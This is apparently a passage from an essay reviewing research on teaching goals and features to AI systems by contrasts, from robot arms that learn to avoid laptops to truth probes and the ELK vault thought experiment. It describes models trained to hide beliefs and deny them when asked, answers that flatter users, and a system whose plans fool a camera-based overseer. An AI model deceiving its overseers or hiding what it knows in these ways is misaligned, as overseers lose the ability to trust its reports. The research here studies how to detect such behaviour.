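A trace provides many more comparisons than a pair of photographs does. If the robot records 11 positions, it can compare each position with every later one, which makes 55 pairs. Ten such traces give 550 pairs. The robot also assumes that all the starting points are equally strong examples of the feature and all the end points equally weak, which adds another 90 pairs. A small neural network then learns a function that fits these comparisons as well as possible.

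Few of these pairs are near misses, because as the hand moves away from the laptop, it may also get lower or closer to the edge of the table. Bobu and colleagues recommend starting at different heights and moving in different directions, so that these other features increase in some traces and decrease in others. The looser rewrites of film reviews helped language models in much the same way.

The method was tested on a real robot arm using six features, including how upright a cup is and distance from a person, which matters more in front than at the side. When an expert taught the robot, the learned features closely resembled the intended ones. Because of the pandemic, non-experts taught a simulated arm. The features learned from them were noisier and less consistently useful when the robot had to learn a whole reward from scratch.

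This is strong evidence for the main objection to the argument about near misses. A person with no programming knowledge can teach the robot a feature it lacks by moving its arm. But the robot already had 27 numbers describing the positions of its joints and the objects, and the orientation of its hand. In Haug and colleagues' terms, the laptop's position hadn't been discarded, so the robot could build the new feature from these numbers.

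The researchers also had to shorten the list of inputs. When the network received positions and orientations together, it learned accidental correlations between them, so they trained each feature on only one or the other. The robot's owner supplied the traces, but the researchers chose the inputs for each feature, which required knowing that closeness to a laptop depends on position and that spilling coffee depends on orientation.

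### Moving the laptop instead

A more direct way to keep the arm's movement from confusing the lesson is to hold that movement fixed and let the person change the scene. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) introduces a method called FERRET that does this. The robot replays the same movement while the person shifts the laptop until the movement is acceptable. Because the arm's path, speed and posture have not changed, they cannot explain why the person is now satisfied.

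For a robot that describes only its own motion, nothing has changed at all. For one that describes objects as well, moving the laptop may still change several features, such as its distance from the robot's hand, from a cup and from the edge of the table. The researchers compared models that represented different relations:

- The older FERL model receives the state of the arm and the position of each object.
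- A *relational* model describes each object separately by its relation to the robot's hand. Ngui and colleagues chose these relations, which include the distance to the object's centre and to the edge of the area it covers. The model also receives the object's type and properties, such as whether a cup is open.
- Two *graph* models represent the scene as a network of points for the hand, the objects and their corners. They have to work out for themselves which relations matter, and these can include relations between objects.

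In one scenario, the robot had to avoid a laptop. In another, a harmless cup stood next to the laptop. The researchers varied the number of traces and repeated the training five times for each number, using different random seeds. They measured the mean squared error, how well the model picked out the areas to avoid, and whether it ranked positions in the right order.

| Lesson | FERL | Relational model | Graph models |
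|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop alone, person moves the arm | Learned the feature | Learned the feature | Learned the feature, but one needed more traces |
| Laptop alone, person moves the laptop | Marked only small areas directly above the laptop | Learned the feature | Marked too wide an area |
| Laptop beside a cup, person moves the arm | Could not separate laptop from cup | Could not separate laptop from cup | Could not separate laptop from cup |
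| Laptop beside a cup, person moves the laptop | Did not connect the feature with the laptop | Came close to the intended feature | Marked too wide an area |

The lesson with the cup shows most clearly why moving the laptop helps. Moving the arm away takes it further from both objects, so no model can infer which one the person was worried about. If only the laptop moves, the arm's relation to the cup stays the same. The relational model can use this because it describes the two objects separately. It also has no feature for the distance between them, so the change in that distance can't distort what it learns.

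Ngui and colleagues attribute FERL's failure to inputs that held too little information about the scene. The graph models had plenty of information, but being free to combine the shapes and positions of any objects seems to have made them less reliable. For the relational model, the edit was close to a single difference because the researchers had already chosen the relations that mattered, an advantage the arch program also had.

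In another scenario, the graph models did better than FERL, reversing the earlier ranking. The robot had to avoid the laptop only when it carried an open cup. The researchers moved the arm but not the laptop. They gave the models ordinary traces with an open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces with a closed one, along which the feature should stay constant. FERL had no input for whether a cup was open, so it learned the same feature for both. The graph models had almost no error with the closed cup. Their flexibility had been a weakness when the laptop moved, but here it apparently helped them learn that one feature can depend on another.

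Ngui and colleagues generated all the traces themselves and have not yet tested the method with other people. Their results show what a well-chosen edit can teach, but an owner might choose badly. For example, most people tidying a desk would clear away the laptop and the cup together, which would bring back the ambiguity the method is supposed to remove.

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) offers another way to teach a feature whose importance depends on the situation. The robot shows a person two scenes and asks which one better respects a particular feature, such as distance from the stove. If the stove is off in both, the person can answer that the scenes are equivalent, however close the robot is. In simulations, this method matched the accuracy of earlier methods with about a tenth as many questions about overall preferences. But the robot must already have a feature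 for distance from the stove, and the person must know what the question refers to.

### Naming the feature

Naming a feature can also help when the robot has it but the demonstrations give little information about it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, which suggests that the person wasn't attending to them, and asks about those features in words. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead asks the person to choose between two movements that differ in the neglected features. Both methods start with a list of candidate features, so they can't ask about a feature that isn't on it.

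Written corrections can change the robot's list of features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system in which a language model edits the list in response to remarks like "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The model can add a feature for the laptop, broaden it to cover all electronics, and remove features that no longer matter, such as distance from a bowl. In simulated tasks that needed all three kinds of edit, the system scored 99% on a reward scale from the worst route to the best, while a method that could only add features scored 69%.

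Supplying the missing feature was therefore not enough, as the weak thesis would predict. But much of the shared vocabulary comes from the language model, which has absorbed common human associations. Its designers expect it to handle widely held preferences easily and to fail on personal or counterintuitive ones. An owner who worries about the laptop will probably get a sensible feature for electronics, but one who wants the robot to avoid a particular chair for personal reasons may have to go back to moving the furniture.

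## Stating goals to systems whose features have no human counterpart

Engineers chose the inputs of the robots that learned to avoid laptops, so a person could usually work out what was missing. A large language model's features form during training, without anyone choosing them. There is no complete list of these features, and some may not match any human concept, either alone or in simple combinations. A feature vocabulary with many such features is an *alien representation*.

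Researchers have used contrasts to look for truth, a human feature, inside existing models. This is easier than giving goals to a system whose features have no human counterpart. If truth is hard to find with contrasts, features that people have never noticed are unlikely to be easier.

### Finding truth with "yes" and "no"

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out what a model had learned about the world even when its answers were wrong. Models learn to imitate text, including text that repeats common misconceptions, so the researchers worked with a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

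Contrast-consistent search takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) describes such texts as minimal pairs, in which changing one word also changes some property of the whole sentence. The method receives no labels, so it has to infer which text is true.

A pair like this already contains two differences, because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, the method subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. It then trains a *probe*, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability that the text is true. Training minimises this quantity, averaged over all pairs:

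loss = (p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, since exactly one of the answers is right. The second penalises hedging. If the probe gives the two texts probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the first term is zero but the second is 0.25. The loss is zero only when the probe gives one text a probability of 1 and the other 0.

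Across five models and ten collections of questions, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and probes trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so the researchers counted whichever reading was more accurate. They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

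### Why the pairs don't single out truth

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy them. The table compares a perfect truth probe with a probe that answers "Yes" to any question that mentions an animal and "No" to any other.

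| Text | Truth probe | Animal probe |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Are cats mammals? No | 0 | 0 |
| Is grass green? Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Is grass green? No | 0 | 1 |

Both probes have zero loss, and both have the same structure as Ed's feature E, which was true when two other features had the same value. The truth probe outputs 1 when the ending matches the correct answer, and the animal probe outputs 1 when "Yes" goes with an animal or "No" goes with no animal. The proof doesn't show that training will produce the animal probe. That depends on which combinations the model represents and which stands out most in its activations.

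Farquhar and colleagues then showed that irrelevant features can stand out more than the intended one. They gave a language model film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative", then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. Both texts in a pair got the same added word, so it didn't distinguish them. Yet the probes' accuracy at judging the reviews fell to chance, and many of the 50 probes sorted them perfectly by the added word. A probe trained with labels could still tell whether a review was positive or negative, so the model did represent that feature.

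Opinions were a more natural distraction. When the prompt mentioned whether a character, Alice, thought the review was positive, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the reviewer's. With a model trained to follow instructions, this required Alice to state her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem. Features that represent what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe can help a model predict internet text. Each set of beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth, so adding more rules of logic may not distinguish them from it.

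A method that used no rules of logic and looked only for the main direction of difference between the paired texts made predictions similar to those of contrast-consistent search. This suggests that contrast-consistent search succeeded mostly because of the contrasts and because truth happened to be prominent in the original questions.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes correcting for such distractions by sorting the pairs into groups and subtracting each group's averages. If "Banana" reviews and "Shed" reviews end up in separate groups, this should remove most of the effect of the added word. But the method works only if the distraction splits the pairs into groups, and even then the next most prominent feature may not be truth.

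### Truth probes in 2025 and 2026

Later tests with more realistic distractions have confirmed the problem. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave a model pairs of solutions to maths problems, one correct and one incorrect. They then altered the prompt so that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered their accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

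Another test used a prompt about whether politicians' statements were accurate, but nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning. Some of these methods had learned from labelled examples of an easier task, so a few labels weren't enough to direct them to the right feature. Canavan and colleagues found no method that worked reliably. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgments as about arithmetic, which is a bad sign for extracting goals this way.

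Labels for the task itself help much more, but their effect may not extend to other kinds of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five types of truth: definitional, factual, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one type worked well on the others but failed when a model changed its answer to please the user, scoring about 0.55. This score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true or honest case above a random false or dishonest one, so 0.5 is guessing. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them, which suggests that the model had a general feature for truth that narrower training had missed.

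Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found an especially clear rival feature. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In some of the model's early stages of processing, the probes were almost perfect on similar statements but got almost every negated one wrong, classing statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. A probe would do this if it detected only whether the city and the country belong together. The problem disappeared in the middle stages. Adding "not" made an excellent near miss because it exposed the rival feature, but a person had to think of trying it.

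Hidden beliefs are a harder test for lie detectors. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. They then trained 13 models to conceal a belief or a habit. On these models, the typical accuracy of detectors that used activations or word probabilities fell to 50–65%, from 81–85% on prompted lies, where 50% is chance. By October, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, had trained more flexible probes on about 153,000 labelled transcripts, and these probes worked very well in the same kind of setting.

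This progress is encouraging for familiar features. Given enough varied and correctly labelled cases, a probe can find something close to what people mean by lying. But the labels came from people, or from models using a definition that people had written, so the same approach can't begin with a feature that nobody can recognise.

### The diamond and the camera

A thought experiment from the Alignment Research Center shows how this affects goals. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions whose predicted videos they would like.

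Some plans keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The video can look identical in both cases, so a person will label both as successes. To predict the video correctly, the system must somehow represent the screen, so it has a feature that distinguishes the two futures. The labeller lacks that feature, whereas usually the learner is the one missing a feature. In terms of Haug and colleagues' teaching risk, the reward depends on a change that the teacher can't see.

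The system's search for good plans makes this worse. A thief might rarely think of a perfect screen, but a system that compares huge numbers of plans by how their videos look may well find one.

People do have a concept of tampering, so perhaps they could just ask about it. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a *reporter*, a component that answers questions using the system's internal state. People train it on simple cases in which they know what happened. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

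- The *direct translator* works out what the system's features imply about the diamond and reports that.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person who watched the video would believe and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator both report clumsy tampering, because a person would notice it. They disagree only when the tampering is too good for a person to notice, and no training example covers such a case. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator fits their labels better because it makes the same mistake.

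The labellers could stage a theft, using a screen to fool the camera, and label it "stolen". A reporter that only imitates someone watching the video would get this example wrong, but people can stage only the tricks they can think of and carry out. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways of making the examples richer and found a possible failure for each. Choosing the simplest reporter that fits the examples wouldn't reliably solve the problem, because translating from a very large system could be more complicated than imitating a person.

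Translation would be easy if the two vocabularies differed only in detail. For example, a person might distinguish between "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" and "abroad", while the system records what is at every point in space. The reporter could then look up the diamond's coordinates and choose the right description. A system might instead predict events from principles about societies, without reference to any individual's wishes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier mismatches, in which the system's features may not look like concepts to a person at all.

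Somebody who specifies a goal by example faces a similar problem even without a thief. Suppose every photograph of a tidy room also contains a pattern that the robot registers but nobody has named. The owner might accidentally separate the pattern from tidiness by photographing other rooms at other times of day. But as with edited sentences, contrasts between examples give no information about a feature that never varied, and the owner can't check whether a nameless feature did. If the pattern always accompanies tidiness, as a reassuring picture ordinarily accompanies a safe diamond, more photographs of the same kind won't help.

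### Do concepts have to come before values?

One response is to make sure that people and machines share concepts before teaching the machines goals. Rane and colleagues support this partly with examples of disagreements between people whose concepts differ. Aristotelian and Newtonian physicists both talk about "motion", but the Aristotelian is explaining changes of quality and the Newtonian is explaining the mechanics of projectiles, so they can't easily assess each other's claims. A young child who thinks that a tall glass holds more juice than a wide one may reject an adult's fair division of the juice.

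These examples show that mismatched concepts can lead to disagreements about values, but not that concepts must always come first. The adult could pour the juice into two identical glasses, and the child would probably agree that the division was fair without having learned anything about volume.

In their earlier, more formal paper, Rane and colleagues put a ceiling on the damage. An observer watches somebody act and infers what they want, but may be wrong about which moves that person thinks are possible. Ignoring this possibility costs the observer at most

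γ × R / (1 − γ)² × d

in total reward. R is the largest reward for a single step, and γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. The mismatch d compares the true chances of ending up in each place with the chances the person has in mind, and runs from 0 to 2.

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the ceiling is 90 × d. Someone who takes an unlocked building for a solid wall has a mismatch of 2, which gives a ceiling of 180. But total reward can only lie between −10 and 10, so no mistake can reduce it by more than 20. The formula is therefore informative only for small mismatches. The mismatch in the story about Alice and the bakery is as large as possible, so the argument has to rest mainly on the example rather than the formula.

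It does so fairly well. In the hardest version, someone who overlooks the shortcuts through buildings reaches their preferred goal in only one of three mazes. Of the 100 people who watched replays, 70% still worked out the preference, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier versions. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with those of a program that accounted for both beliefs and preferences, and at 0.76 with those of one that accounted only for preferences. These correlations rest on four versions of the task, so the difference between them means little. But in the hardest version, the simpler program assigned high confidence to the wrong answer, while most people were right.

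The people and the more successful program had a great advantage because they knew the only possible mismatch was whether the walker knew about the shortcuts. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real settings have countless more features. With an alien representation, nobody could list the possible mismatches, so this method would have nothing to choose from.

### Will capable systems share our features?

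The severity of this problem depends partly on how much the features of capable systems differ from ours. Some researchers expect such systems to share most of our features because they learn about the same world. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, developed by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, a wide range of learners would discover the same useful ways of summarising the world. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the related *Platonic representation hypothesis* in 2024. They suggest that as networks become more capable, they increasingly represent the same things as alike, even if some learn from pictures and others from text.

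Truth may be one feature that many learners would discover. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, point out that if true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, a model that distinguishes them can better predict what comes next. They trained a very small network on text with this pattern. It first memorised individual facts, then over a much longer period learned to separate true statements from false ones without labels. Any model that predicts similar text could benefit from the same feature. Lie detectors also work better on more capable models, at least for lies that a prompt asks for, which fits this view.

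Agreement about which things are alike is weaker than agreement about features. Straight-line distances stay the same when the axes are rotated, so two networks could have all the same distances without sharing a single axis. This may be less of a problem for near misses, because the robot that drew a line from its "not done" photograph to its "done" photograph needed only a suitable scale of distance, and this kind of convergence could supply one. But distances that match on average aren't enough if they don't match for the particular difference that matters to the owner. Systems that learn from human photographs and writing may also be similar because of what people chose to record, so their similarity is weak evidence about systems that learn in other ways.

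The research on truth also gives reasons to expect important mismatches. Ying and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots. In one large model, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 before this training and 0.62 after it at detecting answers that flattered the user. A system's features can therefore move away from the ones people find natural while it learns to be more useful to them. A teacher may need to recheck a system's vocabulary after further training.

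A third group of researchers hopes to build a shared vocabulary instead of waiting for one to emerge. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing new words, both for human concepts that machines need to learn and for machine concepts that people need to learn. A new word should be general enough to reuse and specific enough to convey something precise. They taught a language model one word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made its answers more varied. Both examples show that people can use a new word to control a model's behaviour, but length and variety are concepts people already have.

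In work published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues tested the opposite direction with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. They searched its activations for concepts that were new compared with human play and that another network could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then all did better on new positions.

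The grandmasters learned from examples without first having a name for the concept, which is good evidence that people can learn a feature that has no human name. It also supports the main objection to the argument about near misses. But the grandmasters and AlphaZero shared a great deal, including the board, the pieces, the rules and the aim of the game. The researchers also selected concepts that were likely to be teachable. A concept that people could learn only by studying millions of positions would have been a poor candidate, even though it might matter just as much to how the program plays.

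### What people can add to contrasts

The simplest addition is a description of the goal in words. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test with pairs of poems, where the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. A method that looked for the most consistent set of labels, according to the model, did no better than guessing, because the model had no basis for connecting the sun with a poem's quality. Someone with this preference could have explained it in one sentence.

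Language works if both sides connect the words with the same features. Rane and colleagues argue that fluent conversation doesn't prove this, and that people also rely on shared experience and on correcting misunderstandings as they go. But someone has to notice a misunderstanding before anyone can correct it, and words are least useful for features that have no name.

The owner could also show the robot both photographs and ask what difference it sees. The answer might reveal a rival feature the owner would never have thought of. This assumes the robot can describe its own features and will do so honestly. Cooney and colleagues trained one of their models to believe that the user was a woman and to deny knowing this. The model used feminine word endings when the user asked for a French translation, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. Even an honest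 robot may have to use the nearest familiar word, which could leave out the part of the difference that matters.

Inspecting the features directly avoids relying on the robot's answers, but it requires access to the activations and a way to recognise what a feature represents, from labelled cases or long study like the grandmasters'. The inspector also has to check whether the system uses the feature, because a feature can be easy to read and still have little influence on what the system does. When Ying and colleagues adjusted a model's activations along its most general direction for truth, the model's preference for correct answers became slightly weaker. Adjusting them along directions specific to one kind of truth had the intended effect.

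A teacher could also choose the contrasts in the learner's own representation. The robot's owner could ask it for pairs of scenes that differ in only one of its features, then label them, rather than guess which scenes are near misses for it. This would solve Ed's problem with the blocks, since the teacher would no longer count differences in the wrong vocabulary. For the vault, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a related proposal, which uses pairs of situations that are close together in the system's activations.

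Suppose that in a series of thefts, the thief's screen takes 1 second to go up the first time, and the time halves with each theft. By the tenth theft, the screen goes up in about 2 milliseconds, between two frames of the video. An honest reporter should give nearly the same answer about the ninth and tenth thefts. A human simulator would suddenly change its answer, because a person watching the video would no longer see the screen go up. Training could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the system's activations barely change.

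This assumes that small changes in the activations correspond to small changes in the world. They might not if the system stores what it knows as something like sentences, because inserting "not" changes a sentence only slightly but can greatly change what it describes. The Alignment Research Center also considered the opposite approach of rewarding reporters whose answers differ when the system's internal state differs but the video doesn't. A dishonest reporter could get this reward by using the internal state to choose at random among stories that fit the video.

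Someone must also be able to label the contrasts chosen this way. Two situations may differ in exactly one of the system's features and still look the same to the owner, who would then have to guess the label. The owner of the diamond could send someone into the vault to look behind the screen. This would reveal the theft if the thief had only covered the camera, but not if the thief had left a fake diamond that nobody could tell from the real one.
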